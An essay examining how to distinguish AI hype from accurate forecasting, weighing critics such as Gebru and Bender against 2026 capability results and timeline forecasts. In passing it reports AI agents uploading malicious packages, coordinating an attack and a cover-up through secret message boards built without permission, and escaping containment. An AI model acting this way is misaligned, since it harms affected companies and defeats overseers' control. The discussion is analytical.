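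OpenAI's behaviour over the summer also fits the marketing theory badly. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports that outsiders discovered several of the hacks before OpenAI acknowledged them. In one, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a widely used code library. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been there but called their actions "benign", whereas a company using fear to advertise its product would have had reason to emphasise the danger.

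It is also unclear whether warnings about the future draw attention away from present harms. Houser, a critic of the companies, is glad that the latest wave has more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation, with new activity in states and cities. Some of any resulting laws could also help people harmed by today's products.

A warning, like a promise, can be true even if it serves the interests of the person making it. If a locksmith advertises that he can open any front door in town within a minute, he also gives householders a reason to worry, and whether they should buy new locks depends on whether he can do it.

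### A boast that stayed unproven and one that tests confirmed

Vinsel's charge is damaging only if the critic had no good reason to believe the technology was so powerful, and that has to be checked one claim at a time.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, told clients that it could use personality profiles to influence voters, a claim that remained unproven. It advertised 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million American adults. In 2018 newspapers revealed that it had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users without their proper consent. Many people then blamed it for Donald Trump's election in 2016 and for the British vote to leave the European Union.

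In October 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner reported that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The company's claim to hold 5,000 pieces of information on each person may have been an exaggeration, and staff had worried privately that its marketing overstated what it could do. Nobody has shown that its profiles changed the result of the Brexit referendum or the 2016 US presidential election. Critics who said the company had built a machine for controlling elections were repeating its own marketing, but those who objected to it taking people's data were right, whatever the data could do.

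Claims about hacking, by contrast, gained support from outside tests, though a critic could reasonably have suspected another sales pitch at first. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos model was better than most security professionals at finding flaws in software. That same month, a Mythos model beat a small, weakly defended test network belonging to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed.

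The result shows that the ability people feared is real, so someone who warns about AI hacking in December 2026 is not just repeating promoters' claims. It doesn't show that the models could defeat a company's security team, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

Many warnings combine a tested ability with a forecast that nobody can test yet. According to Futrelle, about 1,200 agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack and its attempted cover-up, using secret message boards they had built without permission. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent.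 The hacking tests make such fears somewhat more reasonable but don't confirm either number, so a critic can accept the tests and still call the numbers guesses.

### Stochastic parrots

Deflationary criticism, the view that a technology can do much less than its promoters claim, makes the opposite mistake when it is wrong. Its best-known slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper compared a language model to a parrot on the grounds that the model strings words together according to how often they occur together, with no idea of what they mean. Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper, which also criticised the models' energy use and the prejudices they pick up from their training text.

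Bender (2024) explains the reasoning behind the slogan. Language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. She argues that a model trains only on the forms, so it can't learn the meanings, and readers supply any meaning they find in its output.

As a claim about what goes on inside a model, this argument is hard to refute, because no exam score proves that a machine understands anything. It can also be read as a claim about what a model can do, which can be tested and has done badly. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens to two people chatting over an undersea cable until it can imitate one of them. The other then meets a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, and the octopus, which has only encountered words, has nothing useful to say. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request and got useless answers, but current chatbots give sensible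 ones.

Bender could fairly answer that the chatbots were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had only two people's conversation. But that would mean the octopus failed because it had too little text, not because it had only text. Newer models also learn by trial and error on problems whose answers can be checked, so they learn something about whether a string of words is right as well as how common it is.

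Gebru told 澎湃新闻 in October 2026 that companies had added many fancy things to raw models such as GPT-3 without changing the underlying mechanism, and that the models were still stochastic parrots. She may be right about the mechanism, but if so, it can produce results that its critics gave people no reason to expect, and calling it a parrot is a poor guide to its limits.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) made this point as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the day of the proof. He soon had to add a note because people on social media had taken the title seriously and were angry that he had used a demeaning term for systems that had just proved the hypothesis.

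Gebru's better argument is about reliability. 澎湃新闻 asked her about a recent incident in which a military AI system wrongly identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that an AI system had written the report and that the report was wrong. Gebru sees this as exactly what a parrot would do, since it sounds fluent but nobody can rely on it even when it happens to be right. Her warning is still a good one after the Riemann proof, because a proof checker can't verify a report about a ship's cargo.

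### *The AI Con* and the summer of hype

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, expanded the argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). In an extract from the book, *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, they write that AI research has always come with hype. They say John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep Norbert Wiener, the founder of the rival field of cybernetics, out of a 1956 workshop.

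The book calls AI "a marketing term". In a passage quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI*, Bender and Hanna say sellers use the term to make people believe machines can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". The claim about marketing is largely right, since the term covers everything from spam filters to chatbots. But the passage also makes a claim about what machines can do. Anyone who thinks finding a new proof requires creativity now has to accept that a machine can do much of the work, or else decide that proofs never required creativity.

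Bender and Hanna also divide enthusiasts into "boosters" and "doomers". According to the design magazine Eye, they think doomers add to the hype by exaggerating how important AI is while ignoring what it does to people and the planet. Vinsel makes the same criticism, and he has interviewed Bender about AI on his podcast, in an episode carried by the New Books Network.

In September 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published an article by Gebru and Bender called "Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype". The Japanese version, *「超知能」近づく？*, begins with Anthropic's claims about Mythos, the Hugging Face attack, the mathematical results that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, and Coxon's resignation. Gebru and Bender ask whether these were breakthroughs or marketing, and answer that experts had found poor security behind the hacks and less novelty in the mathematics than the companies implied. They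 also object to the phrase "rogue model" because it blames a product for what a company did.

Their argument mixes judgements about what the systems can do with judgements about who is to blame. These have fared differently since.

| What the critics say | What it is about | How it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots can't be trusted to state facts | Capability | Still a sound warning, though they make fewer mistakes than they did |
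| The summer's mathematics was less new than it looked | Capability | May be fair to some of those results, but a poor guide to what followed |
| The hacks came from bad security, not powerful AI | Capability and responsibility | Right about the bad security, wrong if it means that the models are weak |
| Companies must answer for what their models do | Responsibility | As strong as before, and more urgent if the models are capable |
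| Companies build AI from writers' and artists' work without permission | Labour and power | Unaffected by what the models can do |

The article was about the summer, so the results of October and November don't directly refute it. But like Gary Marcus's 2022 essay about a "wall", it would have led most readers to expect much less than what followed. Readers who took its advice to treat mathematical announcements as marketing would have been badly prepared for 20 November.

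On the hacks, Gebru says that OpenAI trained its models to exploit weaknesses in software and then failed to shut them off from the internet, so they did what it had trained them to do. This explains how the models got out, and is a good reason to blame OpenAI rather than the models. It doesn't explain how they then broke into another company, which required them to be good at hacking.

She also doubts METR's investigation of the attack because METR has received money from effective altruists, including Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big round of investment. This is a fair reason to want other investigators as well. But the security researchers who found the RubyGems attack and the British government's testers did not rely on METR's account.

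### Does a critic of harms need a view on capability?

These critics' best reply is that their case never depended on how capable the machines are. A data centre uses the same amount of water whether its models prove theorems or write nonsense. A company that copied a novelist's books without permission did so before anyone knew how good the model would be. Gebru argues that if a chatbot tells a child something dangerous, its maker shouldn't be able to blame the chatbot.

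The argument about responsibility is right, and it doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses superintelligence, yet he calls OpenAI's experiments reckless because the company gave ordinary AI agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and contained them poorly. Readers who expect superintelligence can fully agree with that complaint. The political scientist Dave Karpf grants in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026) that AI is not "vaporware", the industry's word for products that exist only in announcements, but he says the promised future is. Those who argue that AI is a normal technology also expect rapid progress, and their view leaves plenty of room for criticism.

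Other harms do depend on how capable the AI is. The merchant ship was in danger because the software did its job badly, but a hospital can also lose its records because an AI hacker is good at breaking in. A critic who says in general that AI doesn't work will tend to miss harms that come from AI working well.

Harm to workers is more complicated because it can begin with what an employer believes. Suppose a publisher hears that software translates as well as people do, and halves what it pays its translators. They lose that income even if the software is terrible. Critics can therefore say that promoters' claims do damage even when false, which is one of the best arguments for attacking hype. But the right response depends on how good the software is. If it is bad, exposing the hype helps the translators, because readers will complain and the publisher may have to pay properly again. If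 the software is good, exposing the hype won't bring the work back, and the translators will need a share of the savings or help finding other jobs.

Gebru also told 澎湃新闻 that she gives no weight to claims from people who leave AI companies, because they should publish their data and code and let other researchers check them. This was a sensible rule for Zuboff's readers, and it still is for most of what companies say about their unreleased models. Some claims have since passed such checks. Anyone can compile the Riemann proof, and the hacking results come from a government institute. If a claim about a dangerous ability is true, waiting for a journal article can also lead to serious harm.

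AI's capability matters most when critics move from asking companies to behave better to saying that they shouldn't build the systems at all. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru says that AI data centres aren't really necessary and that she would prefer many small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. Many people would like that, but whether it could replace the current approach depends on whether small models can do what people now use large ones for. Small models can probably handle translation between two languages, but the new mathematics of October and November came from the most advanced models of two of the largest AI companies.

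## How can hype be told from accurate anticipation before the outcome is known?

A hospital manager considering Watson for Oncology in 2015 had to decide before knowing how well the product would work. A medical student who heard about Hinton's prediction in 2016 had to choose a specialty before knowing whether he was right. People in this position can only judge a claim by how well the evidence available at the time supports it.

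All predictions go beyond the evidence, so that alone can't count as hype. Intemann cites *Hype and Public Trust in Science* (Master and Resnik, 2013) for the idea that conjectures range from well supported to hardly supported at all. Placing a claim on that spectrum takes judgement. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by counting how often news stories mention benefits and risks, but Intemann thinks such counts can mislead. In one study of North American news about the gene-editing method CRISPR, 61.4 percent of the articles discussed risks or concerns, which looks balanced. But many of them raised concerns about "designer babies", a remote prospect, when there were nearer dangers such as edits in the wrong place. A press release about AI could look balanced in the same way if it discussed superintelligence but left out the product's error rate.

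### What is a seller's word worth?

A popular shortcut is to ask who profits from a claim. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry. *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* argues more generally that exaggeration is unsurprising where scientists compete for scarce money.

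This explains why somebody might make a claim, but not whether the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far the claim should move a listener:

odds after the claim = odds before it × (chance of the claim if it is true ÷ chance of the claim if it is false)

Suppose a company tells a hospital manager that its software finds lung cancer on X-rays better than radiologists do. The manager had put the chance of this at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the software works, there is perhaps a 95 percent chance the company will say so. If it doesn't work, the company still needs the sale, so there is perhaps a 90 percent chance it will say the same. Dividing 95 by 90 gives 1.06, so the odds become 1.06 to 4, and the manager's estimate rises to 21 percent.

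The manager has learned almost nothing from the sales pitch, but it also gives no reason to lower the estimate below 20 percent. It would count against the software only if companies with bad software were more likely to make such claims, which may be true in some trades. If companies with good software often publish trials instead, the chance of such a claim might be 60 percent for good software and 90 percent for bad, and the estimate would fall to 14 percent. But a critic who argues this way needs evidence about how sellers behave, beyond the fact that they are selling something.

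Other kinds of news should move the manager much further. The percentages below are invented.

| What the manager learns | Chance if the software works | Chance if it does not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company says it works | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| The company offers a refund if the software misses an agreed target | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Another hospital tests it and reports success | 90% | 10% | 69% |
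| After three years of sales, the company has published no trial | 20% | 80% | 6% |

The last row shows how a seller's interest can count against a product. A company that wants sales will publish a good trial, so a long time without one is a bad sign. Intemann describes hype by omission in news coverage of platelet-rich plasma, which some elite athletes use for injuries. Most stories reported that famous athletes swore by the injections. They didn't claim scientific evidence that the injections worked, but they left out that several trials had looked for a benefit without establishing one.

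Sincerity doesn't distinguish accurate anticipation from hype either. According to *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, self-interest explains only part of the overconfidence, because many deep learning researchers believe their own predictions. But a person's belief in a method is not evidence that it works if they would believe in it whether or not it did.

The same arithmetic applies to warnings. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that AI company leaders may have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow down, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. If the leaders would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, a reader who put the risk at 10 percent beforehand should still put it at about 10 percent, though many people who notice the selfish motive treat the risk as zero.

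### Eight things to check

A claim needs a date and an observable outcome. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this prediction so that events could prove it false, and puts the chance of it coming true at around 6 percent. It gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to also predict what should happen along the way. Such intermediate predictions let people check a forecast while there is still time to act on it.

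Outsiders should be able to examine the evidence for a claim, including the conditions under which it holds. In 1995 American news agencies reported that calcium channel blockers, a type of blood pressure drug, might raise the risk of a heart attack by 60 percent, and some patients stopped taking their medicine. The reports left out that the danger was mainly to people who already had heart disease, and that the studies covered short-acting versions at higher doses than normal.

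A trend is much better evidence if it has held out of sample, meaning that it predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Anyone can fit a curve to ten past scores, so a close fit to those scores is weak evidence that the curve will predict the eleventh.

Forecasters should also state their uncertainty and have a track record on similar questions. The similarity matters because superforecasters with excellent records on geopolitics still greatly underestimated how well AI would do on mathematics benchmarks.

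A claim is easier to trust when someone, preferably the person making it, would lose something if it failed. A company that offers a refund loses money if its claim is wrong. When someone wrongly advises students to avoid a profession, the students and their future patients are harmed instead of the adviser.

A claim about AI progress should distinguish what a system can do from how widely people will use it. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that in most engineering, people accept that a product may need five or ten years after a successful prototype before it is ready for the mass market. A prediction that an industry will change because a system scored well on a test leaves out those years.

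Lastly, people should revise a forecast when the evidence changes, rather than quietly replace it with another. Timothy Caulfield, who studies health law, described in 2018 how the promised revolution in genetics was first going to be gene therapy, then genes that predict disease, and then personalised medicine, with each new promise replacing one that hadn't come true. Greenblatt (2025), by contrast, revised his forecast in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. In August, he wrote that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days instead of the historical 210.

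How strictly to apply these checks depends on the audience as well as the consequences of a mistake. Intemann would allow more enthusiasm in a grant proposal than in a statement to the public, because the experts who read proposals can judge the claims for themselves.

### Four claims, judged on the evidence of their time

The table applies the checks to Hinton's prediction as it stood in 2016, IBM's promises for Watson for Oncology around 2015, the argument for larger language models in mid-2020, and a forecast published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario.

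| Check | Hinton | IBM | Scaling | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date and observable outcome | Yes: five years, perhaps ten | No agreed measure of good advice | Exact measure, no date | Dated, but hard to observe |
| Evidence open to outsiders | Yes, but mostly about photographs | A televised quiz | Yes | Only in part |
| Trend that held out of sample | For photographs | No | Yes, for predicting text | Too recent to tell |
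| Stated uncertainty | A little | Hardly any | Some | Yes |
| Record on similar questions | Right about neural networks, few dated forecasts | Good in contests | Short | Good |
| Who pays for a mistake | Students and patients | Mostly customers | Mostly OpenAI and its investors | The group's reputation, and others if they act on it |
| Ability kept apart from use | No | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Revision | Too early to tell | The promise kept growing | Too early to tell | Yes, with reasons |

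IBM does worst, and this was apparent even without the leaked slides of 2018. The main public evidence for Watson was its win in a quiz, which didn't concern cancer. A trial of cancer treatment takes years, so the lack of one was weaker evidence against Watson in 2015 than it became later. But a hospital could have asked for a blind comparison, which would have taken months, in which outside specialists rated Watson's advice and their colleagues' advice without knowing which was which.

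IBM later pointed to the 230 hospitals that used the product. Intemann would call this figure accurate but of little use for prediction. Her example is the total of confirmed COVID-19 cases that the *New York Times* published for each county in early 2020. Residents couldn't tell from the total how many people around them were infected that week. Likewise, a manager couldn't judge the quality of Watson's advice from the number of hospitals using it.

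The 2020 case for scaling does best if the claim is only that larger models trained with more computing power would predict text better. OpenAI's experiments supported this, and Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar curves for translation, speech and images in 2017. Some enthusiasts also expected general abilities to follow, but that claim had much weaker support because no formula connected how well a model predicted text to whether it could pass a law exam.

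A careful reader in 2020 would therefore have accepted the narrow claim and doubted the broad one, then seen language models pass law exams within three years. The reader would have reasoned well and still expected too little, because the checks guard against hype much better than they guard against underestimation. The best defence is to remember that a failed check only removes a reason for believing the claim. The listener should then return to their earlier estimate of the claim's probability, which may be well above zero.

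### Specific, dated and wrong

Hinton's prediction shows that a claim can look credible and still be wrong. He said how many years it would take software to outperform radiologists at reading medical images, and anyone could look up the image recognition results behind his confidence. In 2026, software still can't read the full range of medical images as well as radiologists do.

Adding a date to a claim makes it easier to grade but less likely to be true, because the event could also happen after that date. Listeners can easily assume the opposite, since someone who gives an exact date sounds well informed.

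Most of the checks that Hinton passed were about accountability. An astrologer could publish dated predictions with probabilities, keep an honest record and revise the predictions every month. After a few years, the record would show that the astrologer was no good, but until then the predictions would look precise. So evidence about the actual task should count most, rather than the number of checks a claim passes.

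Hinton's case against training new radiologists was weak even in 2016. Neural networks had improved quickly at sorting photographs when they had plenty of examples of each category, but some diseases appear in only a handful of scans. Researchers also knew that reading images was only part of a radiologist's job. Bad advice about training would have been slow to correct, so it needed stronger evidence. A listener in 2016 could reasonably have believed that software would soon read some scans very well and still have advised a student to train in radiology.

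### A forecast for 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately and substantially slow progress. They roughly mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

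Their main evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about 1.9 times the historical rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the question, interviewed roughly 15 employees, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would raise the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues arrive at the same figure.

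The estimate shocked Lifland and colleagues, because in August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They mostly attribute the gap to their model being too cautious. A sceptic could attribute more of it to the measurement being too high, since Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. At 1.4, the part due to AI would be about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising.

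Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so because the information could help other developers. Anthropic would presumably have made the same redactions whatever the evidence showed, so they don't suggest that the conclusion is false. METR also lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is far better than omitting evidence without saying so. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

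Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date. A straight-line extension of recent progress gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the speed-up of 1.7. Most of these dates are close together, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods use data from the same company. The acceleration is also only about a year old.

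The *AI 2027* forecasters have a good record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a 2021 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, as reading like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can check the 2021 post against what happened.

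They also revise openly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and listed the new data behind the change. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in August and said that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

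A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they should already have made any change they could foresee. The group has moved its dates earlier three times in a row. If each direction were equally likely, three revisions in the same direction would happen one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasts had been too slow to change.

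The hardest part to check will be whether the forecast came true. Nobody outside a company can observe which researchers it would rather do without, and the company may have reasons to exaggerate or to keep quiet. A substantial slowdown would also prevent a proper test of the forecast. With a range of 35 to 65 percent, neither outcome would be strong evidence against someone who said 50 percent. Only a series of such forecasts can show whether the group forecasts well.

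This forecast is far better supported than IBM's promises were, and the forecasters are much clearer about their doubts than Hinton was. The evidence makes such a system in 2027 a serious possibility. The stronger claim, that it will probably arrive that year, depends heavily on one estimate that outsiders can't fully examine. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, although they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

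### Responsible scepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) offers "responsible AI scepticism", a way to doubt such forecasts without denying what AI can already do. Williams directs it at the "superintelligence perspective", the view that AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people at virtually every mental task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

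According to Williams, a responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts claims about the speed and scale of the change it will bring. One reason for doubt is that the largest and fastest transformation in history is, on the face of it, very unlikely to happen in the next few years, so believing in it requires strong evidence. Such a sceptic doesn't call today's models stochastic parrots, confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy.

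Bayes' rule shows how much the conclusion depends on that starting point. Suppose the evidence of 2026 is 20 times as likely if the superintelligence perspective is right as if it's wrong. Someone who began at 0.1 percent should now be at 2 percent, someone at 1 percent should be at 17 percent, and someone at 5 percent should be at 51 percent. All three have learned the same amount from the same evidence. None of them can justify a probability of zero, but they may reasonably go on disagreeing for years.

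Williams similarly thinks the possibility that the superintelligence perspective is right should strongly influence collective decisions. He knows of no decisive argument against it, so sceptics have to allow that it might be right. A 17 percent chance would give a government good reason to prepare, much as people insure houses against fires that will probably never happen.

He also thinks the best sceptical arguments don't undermine the direction of the forecast, and that this matters a great deal. This seems right for policy, because a country that needs new laws for very capable AI will need them whether it arrives in 2027 or 2037. But it is too generous a standard for judging forecasters. Satya Nadella was also right about the direction when he promised conversational software in "the years to come", and that was little help to the developers who built bots in 2016.

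Some current scepticism doesn't meet Williams's standard. The Stockholm philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi called it baseless to say that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can specify the exact operations a machine would carry out to build something smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument proves too much. He compares it to Nassim Nicholas Taleb's Stone Age forecaster, who can't predict the wheel without already knowing how to build one. The same was true of the Riemann hypothesis in September 2026, when nobody could have written out the steps of a proof without thereby proving it, but Claude and Levent Alpöge had a proof by November.

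The same checks should apply to denials as to promises. Newport wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". He may be right, but the statement gives no date or probability, so it would be hard to say what event in 2027 should count against it. A promise that AI will one day cure every disease is hard to test for the same reason.

### What is easy to measure

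A more basic objection is that asking for measurable claims favours whatever is easy to measure. AI has improved fastest on tasks with clear answers, and those tasks also make good forecasting questions. Somebody who listened only to checkable forecasts would hear a lot about mathematics and programming and very little about judgement, and would probably overestimate how fast AI as a whole is improving. Lorica notes that the estimate behind the November forecast has the same problem.

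Even on these tasks, the abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure", as Kinniment and colleagues put it in the title of their November report.

Beating the superforecaster score on ForecastBench, a test of how well AI systems predict events, is a checkable milestone, but it may not be very meaningful. In early 2026 the median superforecaster in the LEAP survey expected AI to reach it by 2028, earlier than the experts (2030) or the public (2033). Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of those who gave early dates also thought the result would mean little. The superforecaster score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and many of the questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where access to data helps more than judgement.

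One respondent added that with so many attempts, some system would eventually pass by luck. If a system that isn't quite good enough has a 2 percent chance of passing each fortnightly round, it has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once in a year. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down their defeat, but these objections are about the test's design, and anyone can check them.

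Demanding numbers can also be unfair to critics. A teacher who thinks pupils are losing the patience to work through a hard problem may be right even without a figure to support it. If only measurable claims count, companies with test scores will tend to win arguments against people who rely on what they have seen in a classroom.

An outcome can be checked without a benchmark if people agree beforehand on who will judge it. Ten journal editors could read papers without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and say which they would publish. A school could ask outside examiners to watch pupils attempt an unfamiliar problem today and again in two years. Such judges are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. But knowing that only six of the ten editors would publish a paper is still useful, and it is probably closer to what people want to know about AI research than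 another test score.
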